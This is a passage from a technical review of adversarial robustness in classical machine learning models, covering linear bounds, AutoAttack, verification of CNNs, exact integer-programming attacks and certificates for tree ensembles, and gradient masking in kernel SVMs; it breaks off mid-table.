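An exact formula also makes it possible to ask how robust any linear classifier could be on a given task. Fawzi, Fawzi and Frossard (2015), in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*, derived a limit for the average L2 distance between the inputs and the boundary. For two equally common classes with means m₁ and m₂, and a classifier with b = 0, it is

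average distance ≤ ½‖m₁ − m₂‖₂ + 2MR,

where R is the error rate and M is the largest possible length of an input.

The first term is easy to derive for a classifier that makes no errors. The distance from an input x to the boundary is w·x/‖w‖₂ if x belongs to the first class and −w·x/‖w‖₂ if it belongs to the second. Averaging over both classes gives ½w·(m₁ − m₂)/‖w‖₂, which can't exceed half the distance between the means. The second term accounts for misclassified inputs, which are on the wrong side of the boundary but still add to the average distance. This limit holds for any training method, so an accurate linear classifier is fragile if the average images of the two classes look alike.

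Fawzi and colleagues illustrate this with tiny images that contain a vertical or horizontal line. In the 2 × 2 version, every pixel is 0.05 brighter in the vertical images and 0.05 darker in the horizontal ones. A linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly by adding up the pixels, but its average distance is at most 0.1. A quadratic classifier that multiplies pairs of pixels can detect the direction of the line, and its average distance is 0.71.

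They then scaled every image to length 1 and trained SVMs to tell 4s from 5s in MNIST and airplanes from automobiles in CIFAR-10. The distances are averages over the training images.

| SVM | Digits: test error | Digits: distance | Photos: test error | Photos: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 7.0% | 0.08 | 21.3% | 0.04 |
| Quadratic | 1.0% | 0.19 | 15.3% | 0.03 |
| Cubic | 0.6% | 0.24 | 15.0% | 0.04 |
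| RBF, σ² = 1 | 1.1% | 0.16 | 16.0% | 0.04 |
| RBF, σ² = 0.1 | 0.5% | 0.32 | 13.1% | 0.06 |

For comparison, the nearest training image of the other class was on average 0.72 away for the digits and 0.39 away for the photos. The term that depends on the class means was 0.14 for the digits and 0.06 for the photos, so the linear SVM could do little better without making more errors. The full limit is looser, though, because the linear SVM's 4.8% error rate on its training digits adds about 0.10.

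In the digit results, the narrower RBF-SVM appears four times as robust as the linear one. But Fawzi and colleagues found the distances with a search that, as they acknowledge in a footnote, guarantees only an upper bound. The linear SVM's result can be checked with the formula. For the kernel SVMs, a better search might find shorter distances, so if the linear figure is right, the narrower RBF-SVM is at most four times as robust. On the photos, it has hardly any advantage.

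A weak search can make a very fragile model look robust. In the same experiments, the linear digit SVM tolerated random noise of length 0.97, with at most 1% of the noise samples changing the label, but a change of length 0.08 in the worst direction was enough on average. In theory, the ratio of these lengths grows with the square root of the number of pixels. *Robustness of classifiers* (Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard, 2016) extends this result to classifiers whose boundaries curve only slightly, and to attackers who search for the worst change within a random subset of directions. With m independent directions out of d, the smallest change the attacker can find is about √(d/m) times the true minimum, or ten times with 1% of the directions.

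### Why AutoAttack combines four attacks

A CNN's robust accuracy has no simple formula, so researchers try to lower the upper bound as far as they can. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack because individual attacks fail on different networks. It runs the following attacks with fixed settings:

- APGD-CE is a version of PGD that maximizes the usual cross-entropy loss and chooses its own step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set points. If fewer than 75% of the recent steps have raised the loss, or if the best loss has stalled, it halves the step and continues from the best point so far.
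- APGD-T uses the same search with a different loss, and aims at each of nine wrong classes in turn.
- FAB-T looks for the smallest perturbation that crosses the boundary, instead of the highest loss within the budget.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It uses the model's scores but no gradient.

The loss in APGD-T solves the scaling problem described above. Its simplest form is the correct class's lead over the highest-scoring wrong class, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores, and then negated. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 give the same loss, −1/2, as scores of 200, 100 and 0. The version that aims at a chosen class also needs the fourth-highest score, so AutoAttack in this form doesn't work on two-class problems.

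An image counts as correct only if it survives all four attacks. The table gives the accuracy of four defended CIFAR-10 networks in Croce and Hein's tests.

| Network | Clean | APGD-CE | APGD-T | FAB-T | Square | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 93.52% | 89.48% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 35.82% | 0.00% |
| Atzmon and colleagues | 81.30% | 79.67% | 41.16% | 40.73% | 47.99% | 40.22% |
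| Chan and colleagues | 93.79% | 2.06% | 0.53% | 58.13% | 71.43% | 0.26% |
| Xiao and colleagues | 79.28% | 39.99% | 32.34% | 79.28% | 20.44% | 18.50% |

With APGD-CE alone, Pang's network would have seemed extremely robust, but its robust accuracy at this budget is zero. On Xiao's network, FAB-T failed on every image, and the gradient-free attack worked best. Robust accuracy there is lower under all four attacks combined than under any one alone, because the successful attacks fool the network on partly different images.

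Across 49 defended networks, AutoAttack gave a lower accuracy than the original paper in every case but one. The difference was more than 10 points for 13 networks and more than 30 for eight. In the one exception, the original evaluation used an attack with 180 restarts, which needed much more computation, and got 52.81% against AutoAttack's 52.84%. So AutoAttack doesn't always find the lowest accuracy, and Croce and Hein present it as a minimum test for new defences. It remains a standard choice, and *Reducing information dependency does not cause training data privacy* (2026) used it at several L∞ budgets and described it as a popular benchmark.

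### What verification can prove about a CNN

Comparing an exact figure for a linear model with an AutoAttack figure for a CNN can show that the linear model is more robust, but not that the CNN is. If the linear model has a robust accuracy of 60% and AutoAttack leaves the CNN with 45%, the linear model is more robust on those images. If AutoAttack leaves the CNN with 70%, the CNN may be more robust, or the attack may have missed some adversarial examples. Showing that the CNN is more robust requires certificates for more than 60% of the images.

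The linear formula is also a useful starting point for CNNs. Most CNNs use ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. As long as no unit switches state, the whole network is a linear function of the image. *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions* uses this to compute two distances for each image, one to the nearest point where a unit switches and one to the decision boundary of the current linear function. If the decision boundary is closer, its distance is exactly the size of the smallest perturbation that changes the classification. If a switch comes first, the network may behave differently beyond it, so the distance to the switch is only a lower bound on that size.

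To get further, a verifier has to consider what happens after units switch. Take a network with one pixel x and the score

0.15 − ReLU(x − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − x),

which predicts "positive" when the score is above zero. Let x = 0.5 and ε = 0.1. An incomplete verifier might calculate a range for each unit separately. Each can be anywhere from 0 to 0.1, so the score is at least 0.15 − 0.1 − 0.1 = −0.05, and the verifier can't certify the image. But the two units can't both be 0.1 at once. A complete verifier can split the problem into x ≥ 0.5 and x < 0.5. In either case, one unit is zero and the score is at least 0.05, so the image is certified.

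Each undecided unit may double the number of cases, so 20 of them can produce about a million. Good verifiers rule out most cases early, but the general problem is NP-hard, and as of 2026 no known method avoids very long running times on the worst cases. Researchers give a complete verifier a time limit, and any image it can't settle in that time remains undecided. Incomplete methods are faster and handle larger networks, but their bounds tend to get looser with every layer. Both kinds of method work best on small networks, at small budgets, and on networks trained to be easy to verify, such as the MNIST network with the 93.32% lower bound. Croce and Hein noted in 2020 that provable defences weren't yet competitive with adversarial training on CIFAR-10 at large budgets. A low certified accuracy on an ordinary CNN may therefore reflect the verifier's limits as much as the network's weakness.

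A certificate also applies to only one trained network. Certified robustness can vary a lot between training seeds, so certifying one CNN is weak evidence about CNNs in general.

Randomized smoothing provides a guarantee without analyzing the network's units. As Li and colleagues explain, it adds random noise to many copies of the image, runs the network on each and returns the most common label, or no label if the vote is too close. The more lopsided the vote, the larger the L2 distance within which the label is guaranteed not to change. Because the vote is a random sample, the guarantee holds only with high probability. It also applies to the voting procedure, not the CNN on its own, so a study that uses it should also report the voting procedure's clean accuracy.

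## How to attack a random forest, which has no gradient

FGSM and PGD don't work against a random forest. The forest's output changes only when a feature crosses a threshold, so its gradient is zero almost everywhere and undefined at the thresholds. Because the sign of zero is zero, FGSM returns the original input, and PGD stays at its starting point. The forest therefore keeps its full clean accuracy under FGSM at every perturbation budget. Reporting that accuracy beside a CNN's would mistake a failed attack for robustness.

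Suppose a forest has three trees that each make one test. The first votes "positive" if x₁ > 0.5, the second if x₂ > 0.4 and the third if x₃ > 0.7. At x = (0.48, 0.35, 0.1) all three vote "negative", and moving every feature by 0.01 changes no vote, so the gradient is zero. But the attacker needs to flip only two of the three votes. Raising x₁ by just over 0.02 flips the first and raising x₂ by just over 0.05 flips the second, so the smallest L∞ perturbation is just over 0.05. The attacker can ignore the third tree, which would require raising x₃ by just over 0.6.

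Some designers treat the missing gradient as a defence. *SHIELD-IDS* (2026), a system for detecting network intrusions, adds more tree ensembles to its pool of classifiers partly because gradient-based attack directions against them are "largely uninformative". Those directions are uninformative, but an attacker who can read the trees' thresholds doesn't need them. Other researchers use a transfer attack. The preprint *Security Evaluation of Classical Machine Learning Models* (2026) used logistic regression as the surrogate, but such an attack may reveal little about the forest's weakest points.

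Much of the research covers gradient-boosted trees as well as forests. Boosting builds trees one after another, each correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and the model adds up their outputs instead of counting votes. XGBoost is a popular program for this. The "gradient" in the name refers to the training method, and the trained model's output is still constant between thresholds, as a forest's is.

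### An exact attack by integer programming

The flatness also makes an exact attack possible. The output can't change between two neighbouring thresholds, so an attacker who wants a feature in a particular interval only needs to move it to the nearest edge. This reduces infinitely many inputs to a finite, though enormous, list of combinations.

Kantchelian and colleagues search this list with a mixed-integer linear program, which minimizes a linear objective under linear constraints and requires some of the variables to be whole numbers. Each threshold test gets a variable p that is 1 if the altered input satisfies the test and 0 if not. Each leaf gets a variable l that is 1 if the input ends up there and 0 if not. Constraints keep these variables consistent. For example, an input with x₁ < 0.3 also has x₁ < 0.5, so p for the first test can't exceed p for the second. The leaf variables of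 each tree must add up to 1, and the tests on the path to the leaf with l = 1 must have the outcomes that lead there. A final constraint requires the sum of every leaf's output times its l to fall on the wrong side of the decision threshold.

In the three-tree example, let pᵢ be 1 if tree i votes "positive". For an L∞ attack, the program uses one more variable, b, for the largest change to any feature:

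minimize b, subject to 0.02p₁ ≤ b, 0.05p₂ ≤ b, 0.6p₃ ≤ b and p₁ + p₂ + p₃ ≥ 2.

The solution is p = (1, 1, 0) with b = 0.05. For an L1 attack, the objective becomes 0.02p₁ + 0.05p₂ + 0.6p₃, with a minimum of 0.07. For L0, it is p₁ + p₂ + p₃, with a minimum of 2. Kantchelian and colleagues add a guard value of 0.0001 where a feature must exceed a threshold, not just reach it. The program can also include rules about the data, such as requiring exactly one of several yes-or-no features to be "yes".

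No known method solves every such program quickly. Kantchelian and colleagues show why by translating 3-SAT, a standard hard problem, into trees. The 3-SAT problem is to decide whether some assignment of true and false satisfies every clause in a list, with clauses such as "A or not B or C". They build one tree per clause. With 13 clauses, a tree outputs −13 if its clause is false and +1 otherwise, so the total is 13 if every clause holds and at most 12 − 13 = −1 if any fails. Finding an input with a positive total therefore solves the 3-SAT problem. This makes deciding whether any input gets the other label NP-complete, even with no limit on its distance from the original input.

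That result covers the worst case, and ordinary training may produce ensembles that are easier to attack. *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles* (Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, 2020) timed the exact program on nine datasets. For an L∞ attack on a random forest of 400 trees trained on MNIST, the program took 21 seconds per image, so attacking 1,000 images one after another would take about six hours. For a boosted model trained on HIGGS, a large physics dataset, it took 52 minutes per input.

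### Faster searches and how much they miss

Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh also propose a much faster search over combinations of leaves. The inputs that reach a given leaf form a box. If the boxes for one leaf from every tree share a common region, the forest's output is the same throughout that region, and the region's nearest point to the original input is easy to compute. The attack starts from a misclassified input, changes the leaf of one tree at a time, and accepts a change if the input stays misclassified and gets closer to the original.

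Suppose the search starts from (0.9, 0.9, 0.9), where all three trees vote "positive". The nearest point with the same three leaves is just past (0.5, 0.4, 0.7), at an L∞ distance of 0.6 from x. Switching the third tree to its "negative" leaf lets x₃ return to 0.1, which reduces the distance to 0.05. Switching either of the other trees would then lose the majority, so the search stops, in this case at the true minimum. On a larger ensemble it may stop before reaching the minimum, so its distances are upper bounds on the true minimum distance. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh therefore run it from 20 random starting points and keep the best result.

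Decision-based attacks also start from a misclassified input and move towards the original, but they use only the model's predicted label. SignOPT and HopSkipJump estimate a direction by querying the model at many nearby points, and follow the decision boundary inwards. The boundary of a tree ensemble is a staircase of flat pieces, and reaching a closer point sometimes requires going around a corner that is farther from the original. An attack that accepts only closer points can't follow that path. The Cube attack, designed for tree ensembles, makes random changes to a few features and uses the model's score to decide which to keep.

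All these methods were tested on the same boosted MNIST model, which has 200 trees per class. The distances are averages over 500 images, or 50 for the exact program, with pixels scaled from 0 to 1.

| Method | What it gives | Average L∞ distance |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate | lower bound | 0.011 |
| Integer program | exact | 0.014 |
| Leaf search | upper bound | 0.029 |
| Cube | upper bound | 0.056 |
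| HopSkipJump | upper bound | 0.117 |
| SignOPT | upper bound | 0.195 |

HopSkipJump is often used in comparisons that include trees, but here it overestimates the average distance about eightfold. At a budget of 0.05, it would probably fail to flip many images that the exact attack flips with a fraction of that budget. The leaf search is off by a factor of two but takes only a quarter of a second per image.

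The random forests were easier for the fast methods. On the MNIST forest, the exact average distance over 100 images was 0.009, or about two of the 255 brightness steps, while the leaf search found 0.010 and Cube 0.017. With that exact average, at most three of the 100 images can have a distance of 0.3 or more, the L∞ budget that Mądry and colleagues used on MNIST. FGSM would not have lowered this forest's clean accuracy of 90.7%.

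### Certificates for tree ensembles

The same boxes also make it possible to prove that no attack exists. For a single decision tree, one pass over the leaves is enough to compute the distance from the input to the box of every leaf with a different label. The shortest of these distances is the exact size of the smallest perturbation that changes the label. *Robustness Verification of Tree-based Models* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2019) extends the idea to ensembles.

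The certification method first discards every leaf whose box lies entirely outside the budget. It then takes the most harmful remaining leaf from each tree, without checking whether one input could reach all of these leaves at once. If even their combined vote can't change the label, the input is certified. In the three-tree example with ε = 0.04, only the first tree can switch, so the worst case is one "positive" vote against two, and the label is safe.

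The simple version is often too pessimistic. Suppose the second tree instead votes "positive" if x₁ ≤ 0.45, and ε = 0.05. Since x₁ can range from 0.43 to 0.53, each of the first two trees could switch, and the simple bound counts two "positive" votes. But no value of x₁ is both above 0.5 and at most 0.45. Chen and colleagues merge trees into small groups and list only the combinations of leaves whose boxes overlap. Merging the first two trees shows that at most one of them can switch, which certifies the label.

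Checking which leaves can be merged takes little computation because boxes that all overlap in pairs also share a common point. Chen and colleagues can therefore draw a graph with a dot for each leaf and a line between leaves whose boxes overlap, and look for sets of leaves, one per tree, that are all connected to each other. *Versatile Verification of Tree Ensembles* (2020) calls merging Chen and colleagues' main contribution. Merging larger groups of trees gives tighter bounds, and merging all the trees gives the exact answer, though this can again take exponential time. A user can stop at any point and still have a valid certificate.

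The average certified L∞ distance was between 66% and 100% of the exact one on the nine ordinary boosted models that Chen and colleagues tested. For MNIST, both distances were 0.011, and the certificate took 5 seconds per image while the exact program took 367. A cruder approach, which lets the p's in the integer program take fractional values, certified only 0.003. Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh also list L2 certificates for the boosted MNIST model in the table above. These are much looser, averaging 0.013 compared with an exact 0.043.

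For a boosted model that had undergone robust training, Chen and colleagues certified 78% of MNIST test images at ε = 0.2.

Model size is still the main limit on exact verification. *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees* (2025) reports verification times between 0.1 and 1,000 seconds, depending mostly on the dataset, and finds that the time grows exponentially with model size. Its random forests took about ten times as long to verify as its boosted trees. But in earlier experiments by Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh, the exact L∞ attack ran faster on the forest than on the boosted model for all nine datasets. The 2025 paper does not determine how much of the difference comes from the number and depth of the trees, so a researcher should probably time a few inputs before deciding that exact verification is too slow.

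### Seven models on one digit task

Kantchelian and colleagues ran the best-known comparison that used an exact attack on trees, and it ranked forests among the most fragile models. The task was to tell handwritten 2s from 6s in MNIST, with 11,876 training images and 1,990 test images. They tuned each model on the test set because they wanted the best version of each and weren't trying to compare accuracies. They then picked 100 test images that every model classified correctly and, for each model, looked for the smallest change to each image that would make the model misclassify it, measured under L0, L1, L2 and L∞.

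| Model | Test error | Attack |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, L1 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Logistic regression, L2 penalty | 1.5% | exact |
| Boosted trees (1,000 trees, depth 4) | 0.25% | exact |
| Random forest (80 trees, depth up to 22) | 0.20% | exact |
| Convex polytope machine | 0.20% | exact |
| Neural network (three hidden layers) | 0.25% | best effort |
| RBF-SVM | 0.25% | best effort |

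The convex polytope machine finds the highest of 30 linear scores for each class and compares the two maximum scores, much like a small maxout network. The neural network has layers of 60, 60 and 30 ordinary units, so the comparison does not include a CNN.

The two tree ensembles were the least robust models under all four norms, even though the random forest tied for the lowest test error. The RBF-SVM appeared hardest to evade. The neural network and the polytope machine were about equally robust. Logistic regression was clearly less robust with an L1 penalty than with an L2 penalty, which Kantchelian and colleagues attribute to the L1 penalty concentrating large weights on a few pixels.

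Kantchelian and colleagues attacked the neural network and the SVM with projected gradient descent, except under L0, where they used a search that changed one pixel at a time. Either search may miss the smallest change, so the distances for these two models are upper bounds. The distances for the other five models are exact, so the ranking among them is correct for these 100 images. The trees were less robust than both logistic regressions and the polytope machine.

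The gap between the trees and the SVM isn't proven, because the SVM's true distances could be shorter than the measured ones. A better attack could also remove the SVM from first place or show that the neural network is weaker than the polytope machine. A certified lower bound for the SVM or the network that exceeded the trees' exact distance would prove that model more robust than the trees. Without one, the trees' last place among all seven is plausible but depends partly on how well gradient descent worked on the SVM and the network. The study used the strongest available attack on the trees, which avoids the usual problem of a weak attack making them look robust. Any such overestimate would instead favor the SVM and the network.

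Kantchelian and colleagues also trained a hardened version of the boosted trees. In each of 1,000 rounds, they altered up to 28 pixels in every training image, choosing the changes that hurt the current model most, and added the altered images to the training set for the next tree. They increased the tree depth from 4 to 6 to keep the error low, and the hardened model had a test error of 0.20%. It scored higher than even the RBF-SVM under L0, but significantly lower than the original boosted trees under L1, L2 and L∞.

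The exact program couldn't finish on the hardened model within a day, so that model's scores are the best solutions found in an hour, which are again upper bounds. If its upper bounds under L1, L2 and L∞ are below the original model's exact distances, the hardened model is definitely weaker under those norms. But its L0 advantage might shrink if the solver had more time. A comparison that tested only L0 would have missed the weakness under the other norms.

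### A case where logistic regression looked safest

*CARE* (Zhang, Liu and Dong, 2024) reached a very different ranking for security tasks. Its most detailed test measured how often each of 12 attacks got past a detector on CICIDS2017, a network traffic dataset with 80 features. It correctly marks the six gradient-based attacks "N/A" for trees, since they don't apply. The decision-based Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump each fooled the random forest 97.93% of the time, and fooled XGBoost 87.86% and 97.67% of the time, respectively. Logistic regression seemed far harder to break, since FGSM, PGD and two other gradient attacks each succeeded only 6.20% of the time, and *CARE* names it the most robust model.

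The attacks didn't all have the same budget, however. Those that tend to change few features, including Boundary Attack and HopSkipJump, had an L1 budget of 1, and the rest had an L∞ budget of 0.05. Grouping the success rates by budget and keeping the highest in each group makes the results clearer.

| Model | Best attack, L∞ ≤ 0.05 | Best attack, L1 ≤ 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Fully connected network | 99.48% | 98.71% |
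| CNN | 98.48% | 98.71% |
| Logistic regression | 6.20% | 98.44% |
| SVM | 97.93% | 99.74% |
| Single decision tree | 99.74% | 99.74% |
| Random forest | 37.72% | 97.93% |
| XGBoost | 79.84% | 97.67% |

With the L1 budget, every model fails on nearly every input, so the models can't be meaningfully ranked. *CARE* also concludes that gradient-free attacks can make trees look even more vulnerable than deep networks. HopSkipJump fooled the forest 97.93% of the time and the fully connected network 76.56% of the time, but another attack with the same L1 budget fooled the network 98.71% of the time.

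Logistic regression stands out only under L∞, and here the distance formula for linear models could check the result without any attack. An L∞ attacker with a budget of 0.05 succeeds if the size of the score is at most 0.05 times the sum of the absolute weights. An L1 attacker with a budget of 1 succeeds if it is at most the largest absolute weight. For the L1 attack to succeed on 98% of inputs and the L∞ attack on only 6%, the largest weight must be more than a twentieth of the sum. With 80 equal weights it would be an eightieth, so this regression would have to rely heavily on a few features. That is possible, and anyone who has the weights can check it in seconds. (The calculation ignores limits on the features' ranges and on which features the attacker may change.)

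If the weights are spread more evenly, the 6.20% is an artefact. Very large scores may have caused it by flattening the loss gradient that FGSM and PGD follow. DeepFool, which follows the scores instead, succeeded 98.44% of the time, though its L1 budget could also explain the difference. If the formula confirms the 6.20%, the regression's advantage in robustness at that L∞ budget is real, because the rates for the trees and networks are lower limits on how often an attacker can succeed. Logistic regression still wouldn't be hard to break in general.

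The logistic regression results also show how often the decision-based attacks miss adversarial examples that exist. At least 98.44% of the inputs had an adversarial example within the L1 budget, but HopSkipJump found one for only 39.79% and Boundary Attack for only 4.39%. A low success rate for these attacks is therefore weak evidence of robustness, even on the simplest model in the study.

### Trees that held up under an exact attack

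More recent work on network traffic shows that trees can be robust too. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* (2026) tested a random forest and XGBoost on a corrected version of the same dataset, limiting what the attacker could change. Under SimBA, an attack that queries the target directly, the two models still detected 99.8% and 99.3% of the altered attack traffic at ε = 0.5. A search designed for trees did hardly better. Because both searches might have missed successful attacks, the researchers then solved the exact integer program of Kantchelian and colleagues for both ensembles, which confirmed that the trees were robust within this threat model. They write that they hadn't expected this robustness.

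*Attacking Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) allowed the attacker to change every feature, and XGBoost did much worse. On CICIDS2017, its attack fooled the model up to 38.5 percentage points more often than random noise with the same budget. On N-BaIoT, a second traffic dataset, the largest gap was 52 points, at ε = 0.10. The noise control distinguishes a model that fails under any disturbance from one that fails only under a carefully chosen one. The paper warns that its altered inputs may not correspond to traffic anyone could send.

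Random forests and boosted trees may also differ in robustness. In *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026), a random forest scored 0.769 on a robustness measure under Square Attack on phishing data, while XGBoost scored 0.372. The paper attributes the gap to the piecewise-constant structure of XGBoost's leaves, but a random forest has the same structure, so that can't be the whole explanation. Square Attack may have been better at finding the adversarial examples that exist for XGBoost than those that exist for the forest. An exact attack on both models would show how much of the gap is a real difference in robustness.

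The restrictions on the attacker are the most obvious reason the first two of these studies disagree, but the studies also used different versions of the data and different trained models. The exact program accepts restrictions as extra constraints, so researchers could test this explanation by running the program on the same ensemble with and without them.

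## Whether kernel SVMs are robust or only hard for gradient attacks

Unlike a forest, a kernel SVM has a gradient, so FGSM and PGD can run on it. But if the gradient is extremely small or points away from the nearest adversarial example, the attack fails, even though the model may not be robust. This could be why the RBF-SVM ranked as the most robust model in the comparison by Kantchelian and colleagues, who attacked it with gradient descent.

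Studies disagree on whether kernel models are robust. Han and Rubinstein made Gaussian SVMs resist gradient-descent attacks by narrowing the kernel, then broke some of them completely with another attack. Wang (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Simpler Settings*, found that kernel classifiers and neural networks are "non-robust in similar ways". Yadav and colleagues found kernel machines more robust than standard networks.

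### How the gradient vanishes

It is convenient to write the Gaussian kernel with a length scale σ, where γ = 1/(2σ²), so that K(x, xᵢ) = exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖²/2σ²). Differentiating the score gives

∇f(x) = Σ αᵢK(x, xᵢ)(xᵢ − x)/σ².

A training example at distance r contributes a vector of length |αᵢ|·K·r/σ² to the gradient. As σ shrinks, 1/σ² grows, but K falls much faster.

For example, a model could have two training examples, with weights +1 and −1, and no constant term. The input x could lie on the line between them, 3 units from the positive example and 7 from the negative one.

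| σ | K at distance 3 | K at distance 7 | Size of the gradient at x | Smallest L2 perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.24 | 2 |
| 1 | 0.011 | 2 × 10⁻¹¹ | 0.033 | 2 |
| 0.5 | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 3 × 10⁻⁴³ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 2 |
| 0.2 | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁹ | 1 × 10⁻²⁶⁶ | 1 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 2 |

The last column never changes. With equal weights, the score is positive whenever x is closer to the positive example, so the decision boundary is halfway between the two for every σ. Shrinking σ makes this model no more robust, but it makes the gradient almost disappear. (In a trained model the weights depend on σ too, so the boundary does move.)

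FGSM and PGD under an L∞ budget work even with tiny gradients because they use only the sign of each slope, so a slope of 10⁻⁷ moves a pixel as far as a slope of 0.24. Only a slope of exactly zero stops them, as it does on a forest. In 32-bit arithmetic, numbers below about 10⁻³⁸ are stored with fewer and fewer digits as they shrink, and some programs round them to zero. Below about 10⁻⁴⁵, all numbers become zero. At σ = 0.5, the kernel value at distance 7 is already between these limits, where it is unreliable. At σ = 0.2, both kernel values become zero and the attack leaves x unchanged, although there are adversarial examples just over 2 away.

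### When the gradient points the wrong way

If both examples are instead on the same side of x, with the positive one 3 away and the negative one 7 away, the boundary is 5 away, again for every σ. The attack can lower the score by moving away from the positive example or towards the negative one, but these are now opposite directions. The first effect is proportional to 3K(3) and the second to 7K(7). At σ = 6 they are 2.6 and 3.5, so the attack moves towards the negative example and eventually crosses the boundary. At σ = 4 they are 2.3 and 1.5, so it moves away from both examples and never crosses. The direction changes at σ ≈ 4.9. At σ = 1, the first effect is about 200 million times stronger than the second.

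Han and Rubinstein derived the general formula for this switch and looked for its effect in Gaussian SVMs trained on pairs of MNIST digits. They ran up to 30 steps of gradient descent to try to change the label. These are the results for 3s and 4s, with their γ converted to σ.

| σ | Clean accuracy | 3s turned into 4s | 4s turned into 3s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.1 | 99.5% | 100% | 100% |
| 4.5 | 99.7% | 94.5% | 100% |
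| 3.2 | 99.5% | 53.4% | 82.5% |
| 2.0 | 99.5% | 14.8% | 11.8% |
| 1.0 | 99.8% | 5.3% | 1.6% |

Clean accuracy barely changes while the attack goes from always succeeding to almost never succeeding. A wrong gradient direction is a more likely cause than small gradients alone, because Han and Rubinstein rescaled each step so that the most-changed pixel moved by at least five brightness levels. They could also predict which models would resist the attack from the distances between the two classes' support vectors (the training examples with nonzero weight). The attack tended to fail when these distances were large relative to the kernel's width.

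They then tried a different attack on SVMs for all ten digits. Let f₁ be the score of the current class and f₂ the score of the runner-up. Instead of lowering f₁, the new attack lowers the quotient f₁/f₂. If both scores are positive, this has the same direction as lowering log f₁ − log f₂, and the logarithm cancels the exponential in the kernel. With one training example per class, the gradient of log f₁ − log f₂ is

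(x₁ − x)/σ² − (x₂ − x)/σ² = (x₁ − x₂)/σ².

The kernel values have dropped out, and the attack moves x in the direction that leads from x₁ to x₂, however small σ is.

Against ten-digit SVMs with σ = 1, plain gradient descent succeeded about 24% of the time and the quotient attack 100% of the time. The average L1 change was between 17.4 and 18.1, compared with 19.3 to 20.9 for linear SVMs attacked in the same way. So the kernel SVMs, which had seemed about four times as hard to fool as linear SVMs, needed if anything slightly smaller changes. The comparison is rough because neither attack looks for the smallest change, but it is strong evidence that most of the apparent robustness was gradient masking.

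The quotient attack also has limits. On USPS, another set of handwritten digits, the runner-up class's score was always negative, and the success rate rose only from 38.2% to 71.2%. With two classes, the scores are exact opposites, so the quotient is always −1 and its gradient is zero. The attack therefore can't test the SVMs in the table above.

PGD might also have done better where Han and Rubinstein's gradient descent failed. Suppose a pixel of x has the same value as in the nearby examples of its own class. Only distant examples of the other class then contribute to the slope of the SVM's output with respect to that pixel, which may be 10⁻¹⁰. Plain gradient descent hardly changes the pixel, while PGD's sign-based step changes it by the full amount, in the right direction.

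### Kernel machines against networks in 2026

Yadav and colleagues ran the largest of these comparisons. They used five image datasets: FashionMNIST (clothing), KMNIST (handwritten Japanese characters), QMNIST (a version of MNIST), SVHN (photographed house numbers) and CIFAR-10. They also used three tabular datasets, on incomes, phishing sites and bank marketing.

The kernel machines used either the Gaussian kernel or the Laplacian kernel, exp(−‖x − xᵢ‖/σ), which falls more slowly because the distance isn't squared. The three methods for training their weights were kernel ridge regression (which minimizes squared error), kernel logistic regression and the kernel SVM. Two variants of these machines were a random-feature model, which approximates the kernel with many random functions, and a recursive feature machine, which repeatedly reweights the input features according to the model's gradients.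 The networks were a fully connected one, LeNet-5 (a small CNN) and WideResNet-28-10 (a much larger CNN).

For each kind of model, Yadav and colleagues attacked the version with the highest clean accuracy on a validation set. They searched much more extensively for some kinds than for others.

| Model | Settings searched | Combinations |
|---|---|---|
| Kernel ridge regression | 8 length scales (0.05 to 6), 5 regularization strengths | 40 |
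| Recursive feature machine | the same, with up to 5 iterations | up to 200 |
| Kernel SVM | the same 8 length scales, 7 regularization strengths | 56 |
| Kernel logistic regression | 4 length scales (0.5 to 4), 5 learning rates | 20 |
| Random features, ten classes | 10 length scales, 4 regularization strengths, 6 feature counts | 240 |
| Fully connected network | 3 widths, 4 depths, 3 learning rates, 3 weight decays | 108 |
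| LeNet, WideResNet | standard settings | no search |
| Defended fully connected network, ten classes | 2 widths, 2 depths, 2 learning rates, 2 weight decays | 16 |
| Defended LeNet | 2 learning rates, 2 weight decays | 4 |
| Defended kernel logistic regression, ten classes | 2 length scales | 2 |

The CNNs with standard training thus had no search. The defended kernel model had an advantage the other models didn't have, because the choice between length scales of 1 and 2 depended partly on robustness.

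Yadav and colleagues ran PGD (100 steps of ε/10) and APGD-CE, and reported the lower of the two accuracies. They left out the other three attacks in AutoAttack, although APGD-CE alone can badly overestimate robustness, as it did for Pang's network. The L∞ budgets ran from 0.1/255 to 55/255 for ten classes and up to 20/255 for pairs of classes. The L2 budgets went up to 6 for ten classes and 8 for pairs.

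The most striking result is on KMNIST at ε = 40/255:

- Gaussian kernel logistic regression, 73.4%
- adversarially trained LeNet, 28.0%
- adversarially trained fully connected network, 20.1%
- Gaussian SVM, 16.2%
- Gaussian kernel ridge regression, 12.5%

The LeNet was trained with a budget of only 16/255, so this test went far beyond its training. Kernel logistic regression also had lower clean accuracy than almost all the other models. On FashionMNIST, for example, the Gaussian version had 87.0%, compared with 90.5% for LeNet with standard training. The SVM figure is doubtful because a more detailed table in the same paper lists the Gaussian SVM at 3.89% under PGD on this dataset at this budget, and Yadav and colleagues don't explain the difference.

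The detailed tables give a more mixed picture of undefended models. All the figures after an attack are for PGD.

| Dataset | ε | Gaussian SVM | Laplacian ridge regression | LeNet | WideResNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | 0 | 89.6% | 90.3% | 90.5% | 93.6% |
| FashionMNIST | 8/255 | 50.7% | 66.3% | 26.9% | 0.02% |
| FashionMNIST | 20/255 | 8.3% | 30.4% | 0.2% | 0% |
| KMNIST | 0 | 93.1% | 92.6% | 95.5% | 98.6% |
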